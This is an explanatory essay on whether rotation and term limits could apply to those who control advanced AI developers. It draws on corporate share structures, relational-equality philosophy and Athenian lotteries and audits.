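# Rotation and Term Limits for Those Who Control Advanced AI

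## What rotation means, and who holds control over advanced AI

Rotation is a rule or practice of passing a post from person to person at set times. Its most familiar form is the term limit, which caps how many terms or years one person may hold a post. Athens, the Roman Republic and Venice all rotated important offices, and most states with a strong presidency now limit the president's time in office. A newer question is whether such rules could apply to the people who control advanced AI. It revives the much older question of whether people who take turns holding power over one another are closer to being equals than people whose positions never change.

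Elon Musk controls a leading AI developer through SpaceX, the rocket company he founded and runs. SpaceX acquired xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, effective February 2, 2026, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). SpaceX insiders hold super-voting shares, which carry ten votes each instead of one, and Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reports that Musk had 85.1% of all votes. Only the holders of most of the super-voting shares can remove him as chief executive or chairman, and he owns most of them. Public pension officials complained in a letter, reported by Fortune (2026), that "as a mathematical matter" he can lose the job only by voting against himself. Governance scholars from Harvard Law School, quoted in Axios' *Musk declares himself CEO for life* (2026), asked whether he would still be the best leader for the company in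 30 years, at 84.

Few presidents have that prospect. South Korea gives its president one five-year term, and nobody can be elected US president more than twice. At the start of 2020, GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg, found that among presidential democracies, only four of 39 African constitutions and four of 19 Latin American ones set no term limit. Some presidents stay on anyway. Grothe and Vaughan (2026), in *Overstaying Their Welcome*, a study for the democracy watchdog Freedom House, found that sitting heads of state in at least 36 countries had altered the limits or benefited from such changes. The longest-serving leader on their list, Teodoro Obiang Nguema Mbasogo of Equatorial Guinea, had been in office for 47 years in July 2026. Musk founded SpaceX in 2002, so if he ran it until he was 84, he would have led it for six or seven years longer than Obiang had been in office by then.

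SpaceX differs from a country in that it has no police, and selling shares or resigning is much easier than emigrating. Not all political leaders face term limits, either. Grothe and Vaughan note that prime ministers generally do not, because legislators can vote them out whenever they lose confidence in them. A fixed end date matters most where nobody can dismiss the leader sooner. An ordinary chief executive is closer to a prime minister, since the board can fire him. In *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows* (Wang and Binnie, 2026), Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk says that even controlling owners usually leave that decision to the board and rely on their power to replace its members. Musk's position has no end date, and nobody else has the votes to dismiss him.

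### The parts of a rotation rule

"Term limits" loosely covers several choices that a rule-maker has to make separately, including the length of a term and the cap on the number of terms. The Comparative Constitutions Project's *Term Length and Term Limits of the Head of State* (2009) defines length as the number of years a person may serve once elected, and the limit as a legal restriction on the number of terms. San Marino's two heads of state serve for six months, Switzerland's president for a year and Russia's president for six years. A cap on the number of terms limits years in office only if the term length is fixed. While he was prime minister, Vladimir Putin pushed through a law that lengthened future Russian presidential terms from four years to six, which raised the total for two terms from eight years to twelve.

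Rotation rules can also set a waiting period, the time a former holder must stay out before becoming eligible again. Bolivia's constitution of 2004 let a president return once, after at least one full term had passed. Under the Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, a delegate could sit in Congress for at most three years in any six. The Venice Commission's *Report on Term-Limits* (2018), by the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law, sorts the rules for presidents into five models, which differ mainly in how they combine a cap with a waiting period.

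| Limit on the president | What it permits | Examples in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Re-election without end | Azerbaijan, Cyprus, Venezuela |
| No consecutive terms | Any number of returns, each after a gap | Chile, Peru, Uruguay |
| Two terms | Two in a lifetime | United States, South Africa, Ireland |
| Two consecutive terms | Two in a row, and a return after a gap | Brazil, France, Germany |
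| One term | No re-election | Mexico, South Korea, Malta |

Because Russia's constitution limited presidents to two consecutive terms rather than two terms in total, Putin could leave the presidency in 2008 and return in 2012.

Where several people share power, a rule can also stagger their terms so that they do not all leave at once. A third of the US Senate faces election every two years, so the other two thirds always carry over. Staggering keeps experienced members in place, but it also slows newcomers who want to change course, and a designer worried about one entrenched group may not want that.

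How holders are chosen matters as much as how often they change. An election lets voters choose for ability, but it also lets the current holder use the advantages of the post to win again. A lottery among eligible people removes the campaign, but also any test of skill. Either method requires someone to define who is eligible. Constitutions do this with citizenship and age. An upper age limit can act as a term limit, so presidents who want to stay in office have targeted age limits too. Grothe and Vaughan describe how legislators in Uganda and Djibouti removed age limits that would have stopped the incumbent from staying on. For advanced AI, the eligible pool is still undefined. It could be the senior staff of one developer, everyone with the technical training, or every adult citizen. Rotating a post every two years among the same six colleagues would do little for anyone outside that group.

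Two further choices concern the end of a holder's turn. The first is whether the former holder must become an ordinary person again. Virginia's Declaration of Rights of 1776, which the Venice Commission cites, required that legislators and executives "at fixed periods, be reduced to a private station". The second is who may amend the rule, and for whose benefit. According to the summary in the Council of Europe's *Abolishing limits on presidential re-election is a step back in democratic development*, the Commission advised that any amendment prolonging a president's time in office should apply only to future holders. Colombia went further in 2015, when it restored its ban on re-election and moved the power to lift the ban from its congress to a popular referendum or a constituent assembly.

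### Five places where control over AI sits

All of these choices assume there is a defined post. People broadly agree on what a country's presidency is, but control over an AI system is harder to assign to a single post. Here, a holder of control is anyone who can decide what an advanced AI system is trained to do, who may use it, or who runs the body that makes those decisions. Such people are found in at least five places.

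An AI company's owners elect its directors and vote on its biggest decisions. The board hires and fires the chief executive, who sets priorities, allocates computing power and decides when a model is ready for release. Engineers and security staff under the chief executive train the model and have access to it. Governments have legal power over the company.

The same people need not fill all five. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, described the structure that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, set out in October 2026 for its sale of shares to the public. One special share, held jointly by the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost all shareholder decisions. Another gives a five-seat trust with no economic stake the power to elect a majority of the board. Public shareholders hold the remaining 49.9%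 of the ordinary vote, so they have very little chance of outvoting the founders.

The staff layer of control exists because a trained AI model can be copied. The model consists of weights, an enormous set of numbers that the developer produces through a costly training process. Anyone with a copy of these files and enough computers can run the model. An engineer with the right access can therefore take the working system away, which a government clerk never could. Engineers who leave their role keep that access unless someone cuts it off.

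Governments have considerable power over AI developers, but courts can limit it. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), from a small investment-research site, lists an August 27, 2026 ruling in which a federal court in California held that the US Department of War's supply-chain designation of Anthropic was unlawful retaliation.

A rule that rotates people at one layer can leave control at the other layers unchanged. Suppose a law limited the chief executive of any AI developer to ten years, and Musk had just reached the limit. He would give up the title but keep his super-voting shares, and SpaceX lets him elect a majority of the board as long as he holds most of that class's votes. He would choose the directors, who would choose the next chief executive. The risk is that the successor would hold the post in name while the former holder kept making the decisions. Similarly, Putin exercised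 power as prime minister for four years when the constitution limited his time as president.

The Anthropic founders' special share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven remain in the company that holds it. This is a kind of end date, but it depends on people leaving rather than on a set date. Its loss would not affect the trust's share, which Lichtenberg reports has no expiry, or the chief executive's job. A rotation scheme for AI therefore has to specify which layer of control it covers and what happens at the others on the day of the handover.

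### Why concentrated control worries people

Hadshar (2025) argues in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, that big undertakings have always needed many people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon now needs about 1.5 million. Those people have to be persuaded that the work is at least acceptable, and that need restrains whoever is in charge. If AI systems do the work, a small group can act without anyone else's agreement, and fewer staff are in a position to refuse to take part or report what the group is doing.

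She next argues that a company that automates AI research could use each generation of systems to help build the next, and pull so far ahead that rivals never catch up. It could then gain political power by seizing institutions outright, becoming rich enough to bypass them, or degrading other people's ability to understand what is going on. She expects these routes to reinforce one another. She most fears that this power would last, because the people who gained it would probably try to keep it, and their lead in AI would help them succeed. This is usually called lock-in, a state of affairs, such as one person's rule, that later people can no longer change.

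Hadshar presents this argument about mechanisms as uncertain. She allows that there may be no runaway progress, that it may fizzle quickly, or that competition may put equally capable systems in many hands. In her hypothetical example, company executives come to steer a government council because the council relies on their AI systems for advice. Replacing the council's members every two years would have changed little while the same company supplied that advice.

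The 2026 share filings are firmer evidence for a narrower claim, that some founders of AI developers are securing their control with no fixed end date. Founders of other companies do this too. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. It matters little to outsiders who controls what most of those companies make. If Hadshar is even partly right, it does matter to outsiders who controls advanced AI, so a founder's long tenure concerns more people than the company's shareholders.

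### Four obstacles

Term limits would be a natural check on those who control advanced AI, but they face four obstacles. First, they may force out the people who best understand the system they are responsible for. Second, much of the control comes from shares, which are property and have no term. Third, Hadshar warns that people in authority may remove safeguards that become inconvenient. Fourth, the first person to hold decisive control over a very powerful AI system might use it to make sure that nobody ever replaces them.

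## What taking turns does to an unequal relationship

In the *Politics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle reports what the democrats of his time meant by freedom. They wanted to live as they liked, preferably with no rulers at all, but since a city needs rulers, they settled for ruling and being ruled in turn. Aristotle himself thinks a city would do better to keep the same people in office where it can, just as shoemakers and carpenters do not swap trades. But where citizens are equals by nature, he thinks fairness requires that they all share in governing, so they take turns. The equals he had in mind were male citizens, so women, slaves and resident foreigners were ruled without ever having a turn to rule.

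In a city where citizens take turns holding office, each citizen benefits in two ways, because he will hold office himself and because whoever holds it now will have to give it up. A law limiting the heads of AI developers to ten years would give most people only the second benefit, since every head would eventually leave but almost nobody else would ever run an AI developer. Whether the law would make people more equal depends on how much of the benefit of taking turns comes from having a turn and how much comes from the current holder's having to leave.

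### Claims against inferiority

Relational equality is the view that justice requires people to relate as equals, with no one ranked above or below another as a person. The philosopher Niko Kolodny develops a version of it in *The Pecking Order* (2023). He thinks everyone has a claim against inferiority, meaning a claim not to stand below another person in a social hierarchy. These hierarchies are differences in power, authority, or regard, which is the respect and consideration people get from others. Discussing the book, Kolodny (2024) calls noninferiority "a freestanding value", meaning that the objection to hierarchy does not reduce to some other harm that hierarchy causes.

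According to Sharp (2023), in *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, Kolodny starts from common convictions, such as that corruption and discrimination are wrong. He tries to explain them by people's claims to a better situation and their rights against mistreatment, finds that something is missing, and proposes the claim against inferiority to fill the gap. His main case is the state. He thinks that even if a state made everyone better off and used force only with good reason, its subjects could still object to it, because it has final and inescapable power over them and is, "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people". Sharp is not fully convinced. He points out that Kolodny never says which interest a claim against inferiority protects, whereas a claim to a better situation protects an obvious one, in living a good life.

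If Kolodny is right, people could object to the position of someone who controls advanced AI even if that person's decisions benefited all of them. The strength of the objection depends on what Kolodny calls tempering factors, features that make a difference in power less objectionable, or not objectionable at all. Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, lists several. A flight attendant has authority over passengers only on the plane, and a teacher can give students only certain kinds of orders. A difference in power is also less objectionable if the encounter is brief or the weaker person can leave. By these tests, most people's relationship with the head of an AI developer is mild today. Someone who dislikes how Musk runs Grok can easily switch to Claude. Leaving would be much harder if employers, banks and government offices all used the same system to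 decide whom to hire, lend to or investigate.

People cannot easily get away from a state either, so Kolodny sets further conditions for its officials. There must be impersonal reasons for giving them power, and they should have no more discretion than those reasons justify. The people subject to them should also have an equal opportunity to influence how officials use their power. This last condition, Equal Influence, is central to his defence of democracy. If I have as much influence over an official as anyone else does, no fellow citizen ranks above me because of what the official does.

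Rotation has a small part in this account. Sharp describes Kolodny as saying that taking turns shortens the time one spends subject to a particular person's power. Sharp finds Kolodny "too dismissive" of rotation and of filling posts by lot. He argues that voting does not make people the equals of whoever wins. A bondsman who joins a million others in choosing their next master is still in servitude, and nobody is the equal of an absolute monarch just because the monarch won an election. Sharp reads Kolodny as agreeing that equal influence is only part of the answer. That leaves room for other devices, and Sharp suggests rotation, lot and referendums alongside elections.

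The case of the bondsmen is a problem for rotation too. If they got a new master every year without voting, they would still be bondsmen and would have the same things to fear from each one. Rotation shortens each master's tenure without reducing his powers. Sharp proposes rotation only as one device among several and does not say how much it would add.

Kolodny's theory may need short terms more than he suggests. Wilson (2024), in a review also titled *The Pecking Order*, explains that Kolodny wants the people to control their highest officials by choosing who holds office, constraining or overruling them when needed, and giving them instructions that they follow. Wilson thinks this would take short terms of office, so that voters choose often. The public has no such choice over who runs AI developers. Musk, for example, has most of the votes at SpaceX, and people who merely use Grok have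 none. Governments can overrule a developer on some matters, which gives citizens a little of the control Kolodny wants. Apart from that, a term limit for chief executives would only shorten the time people spend under each one.

### Two castes that swap places

Philosophers have a test case for an arrangement in which everyone gets a turn in power. It goes back to David McKerlie, and Juliana Bidadanure uses it in *Justice Across Ages* (2021). Two castes in a feudal society swap positions every twenty years, so that each dominates the other in turn. At the end of their lives, the members of both castes will have been masters for as long as they were slaves. This is changing-places equality, in which people are unequal at each moment but swap positions so that their whole lives come out equal.

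The case challenges a common way of thinking about fairness. Cass (2023), in *Relational and Distributive Equality*, explains that people who care about the distribution of goods such as income usually compare whole lives. One reason is that it need not be unfair for someone to have more if she worked harder or made better choices, and it takes a long period to see who did what. Another is that any period shorter than a life seems arbitrary. If we compare whole lives, the two castes are equal, at least for people who spend as long on top as underneath. But someone born into Caste 1 at the start of its turn who died at sixty would have spent forty years on top and twenty underneath.

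Bidadanure thinks the arrangement is wrong whatever the totals. In *Relational Equality Between Age Groups*, she argues that we have reason to look at whole lives when judging whether a distribution is fair, but not when judging how people relate to one another. For that, she says, we should look for hierarchies of status, respect and power that exist at the time. Lippert-Rasmussen (2023), in *Moral Equality and Age Discrimination*, summarises her view as a concern that people relate as equals at any given moment.

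He had earlier described a milder case, in which one person serves another for the first forty years of their lives and they trade places for the last forty. Both know about the switch from the start, and he writes that this knowledge "colours our relation at any given point in time". He argues that if relational equality is about whole lives, it allows this arrangement.

Cass first considers a simple explanation of why these two might count as equals. If each person gets one "power point" for every year as master, both end up with forty, so both have had the same amount of whatever is good about being in charge. Cass rejects this because relational egalitarians care about the relationship, and do not think power over others is a good that everyone should get a fair amount of. This relationship could damage the servant's self-respect and make the master arrogant in both halves of their lives.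 If two people are not equals at any time, it is strange to say they were equals over the whole eighty years.

Cass makes a similar point about autonomy, the ability to live by one's own choices. Suppose a score of 5 means extensive opportunities and 0 means that a person lacks even the basic conditions for living autonomously. One life scores 2 for its first half and 3 for its second. Another scores 5 and then 0. Both total 5, but in the second life a person lives autonomously only half the time, and Cass thinks the good half does not make up for that. If he is right, people need a minimum of some things at all times, and an excess in one period cannot make up for a shortfall in another.

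Taking turns controlling advanced AI would not give people equal total power over their lifetimes. If a country with 250 million adults drew a new head of its only AI developer by lot every year, each person would have a one in five million chance of a turn over fifty years of adult life. If a council of 500 did the job instead, also for a year at a time, the chance would rise to one in 10,000. Athens could offer much better odds because it had far fewer citizens. In a large country, a lottery gives everyone an equal chance of holding power, which is worth something, but nearly everyone would go through life without ever holding it.

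### What people gain from expecting a change

Cass thinks a better argument for taking turns depends on what people expect. The current master knows that the servant will one day be master, and may hold back from abusing his power in case the servant retaliates later. Both also know that their ranks are temporary, so they have less reason to think of either one as fundamentally inferior. Cass mentions Lippert-Rasmussen's variation, in which both people forget the past whenever they switch places and don't know that they will switch again. Each spends as many years as master and as servant as before, but the relationship seems worse, so knowing about the switch must make some difference.

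Cass asks whether one of them is still really a master if these effects are strong. He suggests that part of being a master is that the two never trade places. Perhaps, then, they are unequal in name only.

However, fear of payback does not always restrain a master. In the forty-year case, the second master will never be a servant again, and so has nothing to fear from the other person. Even the first master has little to worry about early on, because the switch is decades away. Among the castes, a master near the end of a twenty-year turn has more reason for restraint than one at the beginning. Short terms solve most of this problem, as long as there is always another switch to come.

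How much the person who controls advanced AI has to fear after leaving depends mostly on who comes next. A chief executive who expects an independent successor to examine the company's records has a reason to be careful, but one who can choose the successor has much less reason. If Musk had to give up the chief executive's job but kept his votes, for example, he would have little to fear from a successor who owed him the job. The same would be true of anyone who left with enough money, influence or AI capability to be out of a successor's reach. Fear of a successor could also backfire, because a holder who has already abused the position has a strong reason to stay in it.

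Still, some restraint can survive even if most people never have a turn. Someone who sets rules for how an AI system may profile people, and who expects to be an ordinary person in two years, expects to live under those rules. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, describes Kolodny's related condition for officials, that what they do should apply to themselves as well as to other citizens. This kind of restraint can work without the public taking revenge or taking over, but only if former holders lose the privileges of the post. A billionaire who could buy a private version of the system would not be living under the same rules as everyone else.

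Rotation's effect on how people see themselves is harder to preserve when few people will ever get a turn. Cass's servant can say, "I may be their servant now, but later I will be their master", but a person with a one in five million chance of holding the post cannot. She at least has a reason not to look up to the current holder, since he got the post by luck and will soon be an ordinary person again. If the post rotates among six senior colleagues at one company, she lacks even that reason, because she was never in the draw.

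In his replies to critics in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, Kolodny (2025) distinguishes having power over someone from having more power than they do. A person in bondage has one identifiable master, while a person in a lower caste may have no individual master, yet every member of the higher caste counts as her superior. Rotating control of an AI developer among a few insiders would prevent any one of them from being in charge for long. But if the group's membership never changed, the insiders would still stand above everyone else, as a higher caste does. In that case, who is eligible matters more to people outside the group than how long each turn lasts.

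### Powers that nobody should have for any length of time

Cass does not think that expecting to swap roles always prevents domination. Suppose the master can restrict the servant's movements, or decide whom the servant associates with, without being punished. Even if he never does so because he fears what will happen when they trade places, Cass says he still dominates the servant. The swap makes the arrangement less unequal, but one of them is still the other's master.

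Some inequalities seem harmless if people take turns. Cass's example is two flatmates who agree to take turns doing all the housework, a year at a time, because this is more efficient than sharing it. One of them is always serving the other, but they agreed to it, they both know the reason, and neither can interfere with the other's basic freedoms. Similarly, parents have a great deal of power over young children, who will later have the rights of adults and perhaps children of their own. But Cass objects to the ancient Roman law that let fathers kill their children, even though a son might become a father in turn. On his view, relational equality sets conditions that must hold all the time, and once they do, taking turns can make some of the remaining inequalities acceptable.

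This gives a way to sort the powers of people who control advanced AI. People could probably take turns deciding which product to release next, or how to divide computing power between research and customers. Secretly instructing a model to spread misleading claims about an election to the millions of people who rely on it, or cutting a critic off from a system she needs for her work with no appeal, don't seem like powers people could take turns holding. Someone with a two-year term could still do these things for two years. Unlike the flatmates, most of the public also never agreed to the arrangement, which is a reason to be stricter about what counts as harmless.

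Lippert-Rasmussen complicates this by arguing that domination and inequality are different problems. If two people could each shoot the other at any time but hold back out of respect, each dominates the other by the usual definition, but neither is the superior. He thinks this situation is clearly undesirable but not unequal. Similarly, if two AI developers could each cripple the other, their heads might deal with one another as equals, but that would not help people who could not retaliate against either.

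### A replaced master is still a master

Philip Pettit, a political philosopher at Princeton, thinks domination is the central problem, and his view gives rotation a much smaller role. He draws on the ancient Roman contrast between a slave and a free person. He defines domination as the power to interfere more or less at will in another agent's choices. Interference includes force, threats and deceiving someone about their options. He is most concerned with basic liberties, the choices that matter for flourishing in a given society, such as where to live, whom to associate with and what to say.

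An agent can dominate others without doing anything. Pettit gives the example of an employer who could fire employees for speaking for or against the government but lets them speak freely at election time. They can say what they want only because the employer is willing to let them, so they are not free in his sense. He thinks people should have enough protection to look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

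Pettit does not discuss rotation, but on his definition a new master dominates people just as the old one did. If the head of an AI developer can use its systems to deceive anyone he likes about their options, replacing him after five years gives that power to somebody else. Rotation would help only if the prospect of losing the post limited what the holder could do. This is possible in principle, since Pettit accepts that norms and the threat of ostracism can sometimes constrain people as laws do. But a holder who chooses his own successor is unlikely to face a reliable enough threat.

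Kolodny objects that the non-domination view asks for too much. If you are dominated whenever someone could interfere with you, then any group of people who might join forces against you already dominates you, and nobody can ever be free. Pettit replies that Kolodny confuses two kinds of possibility. An existing agent may already have the power to interfere with you if it wants to, or some agent may come to have that power. Pettit counts only the first as domination and treats the second as a risk to worry about in proportion to how likely it is. So strangers who could overpower you together, but do not know it, do not dominate you.

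The distinction helps identify when someone's power over AI begins and ends. A person next in line to run a developer may come to have power over others but does not have it yet. A former head who kept a copy of the model weights, and has the computers to run them, can still use the system, so if he dominated people during his term, he still dominates them after it.

Pettit also objects to Kolodny's account, which he reads as saying that greater power makes someone a superior only if he uses or welcomes it, or if the weaker person submits to it. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, law and custom give Torvald power over his wife Nora. Pettit says that on Kolodny's view, Nora's problem would disappear if Torvald meant her well and regretted his power. By that reasoning, people would need no protection from a well-meaning head of an AI developer who never used his power against them, and a term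 limit would add nothing. Pettit's objection may be too hard on Kolodny. Pettit admits it is unclear whether Kolodny wants constitutions to force officials to meet his conditions or only expects them to. The popular control that Wilson describes also lets people choose and overrule officials whatever their intentions.

Kolodny and Pettit also disagree about organisations. Kolodny holds that only a natural person can be someone's superior, so any claim against inferiority to a company must be a claim against the people behind it. Regularly replacing those people then answers at least part of the objection. Pettit thinks that organisations can dominate people too. If so, an AI developer could dominate its users however often it replaced its chief executive. Icardi describes Dorothea Gädeke's version of the non-domination view, on which domination depends on lasting positions in a social structure.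 A mugger who catches someone alone in a park has a chance advantage that ends when a passer-by turns up, whereas a man who attacks a woman in a society with sexist norms has a lasting one. On Gädeke's view, rotation would change who occupied a dominating position without changing the position.

Someone else could limit what the person in the position can do, but then somebody has to limit whoever does the limiting. Kolodny argues that if the people as a whole can check the state, they also have the power to dominate any individual. Pettit answers by comparing a local council, which can make whatever plans it thinks best to keep the public safe, with lifesavers on a beach, who have set responses to a few emergencies. Citizens who check their government by voting and going to court are like the lifesavers, since they have no shared plan for persecuting one person. If a rotating council of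 citizens that oversaw AI developers could give them any instruction it liked, its members would have, during their terms, the power that the council existed to restrain. They would be much closer to the lifesavers if they could only approve or block a release, for reasons that the law set out in advance. Even then the reasons would have to be narrow. Pettit notes that lifesavers with unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim would dominate everyone on the beach.

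## Athens: one-year posts filled by lot

Athens chose the citizens on its governing council by lot every year, and it limited the council's powers even though members served for only a year. The *Constitution of the Athenians*, written by Aristotle or one of his pupils late in the fourth century BC, describes the system. The Council of 500 prepared business for the Assembly, the open meeting where citizens voted, and the Assembly could not vote on anything that the Council had not considered first. The Council had once been able to fine, imprison and execute people. Then a man named Eumelides rescued Lysimachus, whom the Council had already handed over to the executioner, and insisted that only a court could sentence a citizen to death. A court acquitted Lysimachus, and the Athenians passed a law that gave the courts the final decision on the Council's sentences and fines.

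### From the draw to the audit

Athens divided its citizens into ten tribes, and each tribe supplied fifty councillors. Each tribe's seats belonged to its demes, the villages and city districts where citizens registered. Hansen (2006) argues in *Studies in the Population of Aigina, Athens and Eretria* that each deme drew lots among volunteers aged at least thirty. Each tribe's councillors ran the Council's daily business for about five weeks, a tenth of the year, and then handed over to those of another tribe.

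Every day these fifty drew lots for a chairman, who served for one night and one day and could never hold the post again. He kept the public seal and the keys to the sanctuaries that held the city's treasure and records. When the Council or the Assembly met, he drew lots to choose nine men from the other nine tribes, and then one of the nine to preside. This left very little time for anyone to find and bribe the man presiding.

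An AI developer could imitate this by giving the credentials that unlock its model weights to a different person each day. Anything an Athenian stole during his day with the keys would be missing afterward, but someone with a day's access to model weights could copy them and leave the originals in place, so after a year 365 people would have had the chance to take a copy.

Hansen (1980) estimates in *Seven Hundred Archai in Classical Athens* that Athens had about 700 magistrates a year, not counting the councillors. An earlier estimate was about 350, close to the number in Aristotle's list, but Hansen found at least ninety posts missing from that list. Many magistrates worked in boards of ten that inspected markets, repaired temples or let out public contracts. According to Aristotle, a man could hold military posts any number of times, sit on the Council twice, and hold any other post once.

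Athenians tried to cheat the lottery. The demes used to fill some of the magistracies, but they began selling them, so the city moved the draw for nearly all of these posts to the whole tribe. The courts took even more care, drawing lots to decide which jurors would sit, which court each would go to, and which magistrate would preside. They also drew lots for the man who hung up the jurors' name tickets, because someone who always did that job might learn to tamper with the results. If a lottery chose the people who oversee AI, whoever ran it would be an obvious target for bribes.

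Before taking office, each new magistrate went through a scrutiny. According to Aristotle, examiners asked each of the nine archons, the city's traditional chief magistrates, who his parents and grandfathers were, where his family tomb was, whether he treated his parents well, and whether he had paid his taxes and served in the army. Then they asked if anyone wanted to accuse him. If nobody did, a single person at one time cast the vote, but later everyone had to vote, in case a bad candidate had got rid of his accusers. The outgoing Council examined the men who would replace it, and anyone it rejected could appeal to a court.

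None of these questions tested whether the candidate could do the job. A similar scrutiny for people who oversee AI could ask whether they own shares in a developer or have been promised a job at one, without testing their technical knowledge.

The checks continued after the scrutiny. Ten times a year, the Assembly voted on whether the magistrates were doing their duties properly, and auditors drawn from the Council checked their accounts. When a magistrate left office, another board of ten auditors examined his accounts and brought them before a court. If the jury found that he had embezzled money or taken bribes, he had to pay ten times the amount. Even if he passed this audit, anyone could bring a further charge within three days to an examiner who sat in the marketplace.

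An audit like this works well for money, because auditors can compare the accounts with what is in the treasury. Auditors of someone who had controlled an AI system would need a full record of that person's instructions to it, in a form the person could not edit.

### Who never had a turn

Slaves, resident foreigners and women could hold none of these posts. Stoa's *Dēmos*, an online guide to Athenian democracy, explains that women had a kind of citizen status but no political rights. When a young man turned eighteen, the members of his deme voted on whether he was old enough, free, and the child of two citizens. If they decided he was not free, he could appeal to a court, but if he lost, the state sold him into slavery.

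Nobody knows exactly how many people this left out. Demetrius of Phaleron, who ruled Athens from 317 to 307 BC, counted 21,000 citizens, 10,000 resident foreigners and 400,000 slaves. Hansen dismisses the last figure as a guess, because Greek cities never counted their slaves. He thinks there were about 30,000 adult male citizens for much of the fourth century. If he is right and 250,000 to 300,000 people lived in Athens and its territory, at most about one person in eight could ever hold office.

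Even people who had done a great deal for the democracy could be refused citizenship. According to the *Lives of the Ten Orators* (translated by H. N. Fowler, 1936), Lysias, a speechwriter whose father had moved to Athens from Syracuse, gave exiled democrats 2,000 drachmas and 200 shields to help them return to power. The Assembly voted to make him a citizen, but a politician named Archinus challenged the grant because the Council had not voted on it first, and it was void. Lysias spent the rest of his life in Athens without a vote or the right to hold office. Aristotle praises Archinus for also blocking a proposal to make citizens of everyone who had come back with the democrats, since some of them were slaves.

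The democrats were in exile because thirty men had taken over the city in 404 BC with backing from Sparta, which had just defeated Athens in war. The Thirty kept a Council of 500, but they filled it and the other offices from a thousand candidates they had selected. Later they drew up a list of 3,000 citizens who would share in government, and kept adding and removing names. They also gave themselves the power to kill any citizen who was not on the list. Aristotle says that they killed at least 1,500 people. After the democrats won, the amnesty covered even the Thirty, provided that they submitted their accounts for audit like other magistrates.

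The Council under the Thirty had the usual number of seats, but the rulers controlled the list from which its members were chosen. A lottery to choose AI overseers would have the same weakness if the developers or the government of the day drew up the list of qualified candidates.

### How many people can have a turn

Hansen estimates how many Athenians served on the Council from the rule that its chairman held the post for one day and could never hold it again. The Athenian year averaged 365 days, so the Council needed about 365 members each year who had never been chairman. Most men in their second year on the Council would already have had a turn, so if they had filled many of the seats, too few members would have been eligible. Hansen concludes that no more than about 100 of the 500 members were serving for a second time, which leaves about 400 newcomers a year.

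With 30,000 citizens, close to 1,000 men turned eighteen each year. If 400 men joined the Council for the first time each year, about four in ten of those who reached eighteen would have served. In Hansen's population model, only about 800 of the 1,000 lived to thirty, the minimum age for the Council, and about half of them would have served. More than a third of the men who reached eighteen would have spent a day in charge of the keys and the seal.

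If Athens had only 21,000 citizens, as some historians think, an even higher share of men must have served on the Council. About 700 men would have turned eighteen each year, so 400 newcomers to the Council each year would mean that about 70% of those who reached thirty served. Hansen thinks this is too high, partly because the surviving names of councillors include more rich men than we would expect if nearly everyone had served.

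Nothing close to this is possible for advanced AI. Suppose a council of 100 people had the final say over the world's most powerful systems, and a lottery replaced all of them every year. After fifty years, 5,000 people would have served, or about one in 1.6 million of the world's 8 billion people. The share would be even smaller if we counted everyone born during those years. Shorter terms would not help much. If all 100 seats changed hands every day, about 1.8 million people would serve in fifty years, which is still only one in 4,400, and none of them would have time to learn what they were deciding.

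Athens could give so many people a turn because it had many posts for its size. Each year the Council took in one newcomer for every 75 citizens, and the city also had hundreds of magistracies. The world would need to put more than 100 million new people in control of AI every year to match the Council alone. Local panels could give more people a turn by deciding how a school or a hospital uses AI. But decisions about what a leading model is trained to do affect everyone who uses it, and they need only a few people.

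Rotation could stop anyone from controlling AI permanently, even though not everyone would get a turn. Whether members actually leave, and what they can do while in office, matter most to the 1.6 million other people for every council member.

### Posts that needed skill

Rules against serving again also use up candidates. The deme of Halimous had to supply three councillors a year, and a man in a lawsuit claimed that it had only about 85 citizens. Hansen calculates that with so few, Halimous could have filled its seats only if everyone who lived to thirty served straight away and half of them served again. He suspects that the man was understating the number. For AI, the council of 100 would have this problem if its members had to be experts. If only 1,000 people were qualified and nobody could serve twice, it would run out of candidates in ten years unless more people trained.

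Athens avoided this problem by assuming that an ordinary citizen could do most jobs. It made a few exceptions and elected its military officers, the treasurer of the military fund, the commissioners of the fund that paid for public festivals, and the superintendent of the city's springs. Taylor (2007), in *From the Whole Citizen Body?*, found that the lottery spread posts widely across Athenian territory, while elections favoured men from demes near the city.

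Elections did not always reward relevant skill. Taylor mentions Nikomachides, a soldier in a story by Xenophon, who complained that he had not been elected general despite his many wounds. The voters chose a man who knew more about business than war.

The Athenians could re-elect their ten generals without limit, and they chose Pericles repeatedly. But they could also remove a general during his term. If the Assembly voted that he was not doing his duty, he stood trial and got his post back only if the jury acquitted him. The Athenians removed Pericles and fined him near the end of his career, according to UMass Boston's guide to their democracy.

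These checks had drawbacks. Aristotle writes that after the naval victory at Arginusae, the people condemned all ten generals in a single vote, though some of them had not been in the battle. The University of Vermont's *Athenian Democracy* suggests that fear of losing an election or of the end-of-term examination made some generals indecisive. Its main example is Nicias, who led the disastrous expedition to Sicily.

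Pericles could have had influence without a post. Taylor points out that Athenians could gain power by speaking in the Assembly, and there was no term limit on that. But the generalship gave him a position he could keep while most other officials left after a year. If a rotation scheme for AI exempted a developer's head of research because nobody else could do the job, that person could easily become the most powerful one there. Everyone else would be new and would depend on the head of research to explain how the systems worked.

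### Lycurgus and his friends

Unlike the generals, the elected finance officers could not stay on indefinitely. According to the *Lives*, a law barred anyone from being treasurer of the public funds for more than four years, but Lycurgus managed the money for twelve, from 338 to 326 BC by the translator's dates. He won the first election in his own name, and after that he entered a friend's name and did the work himself.

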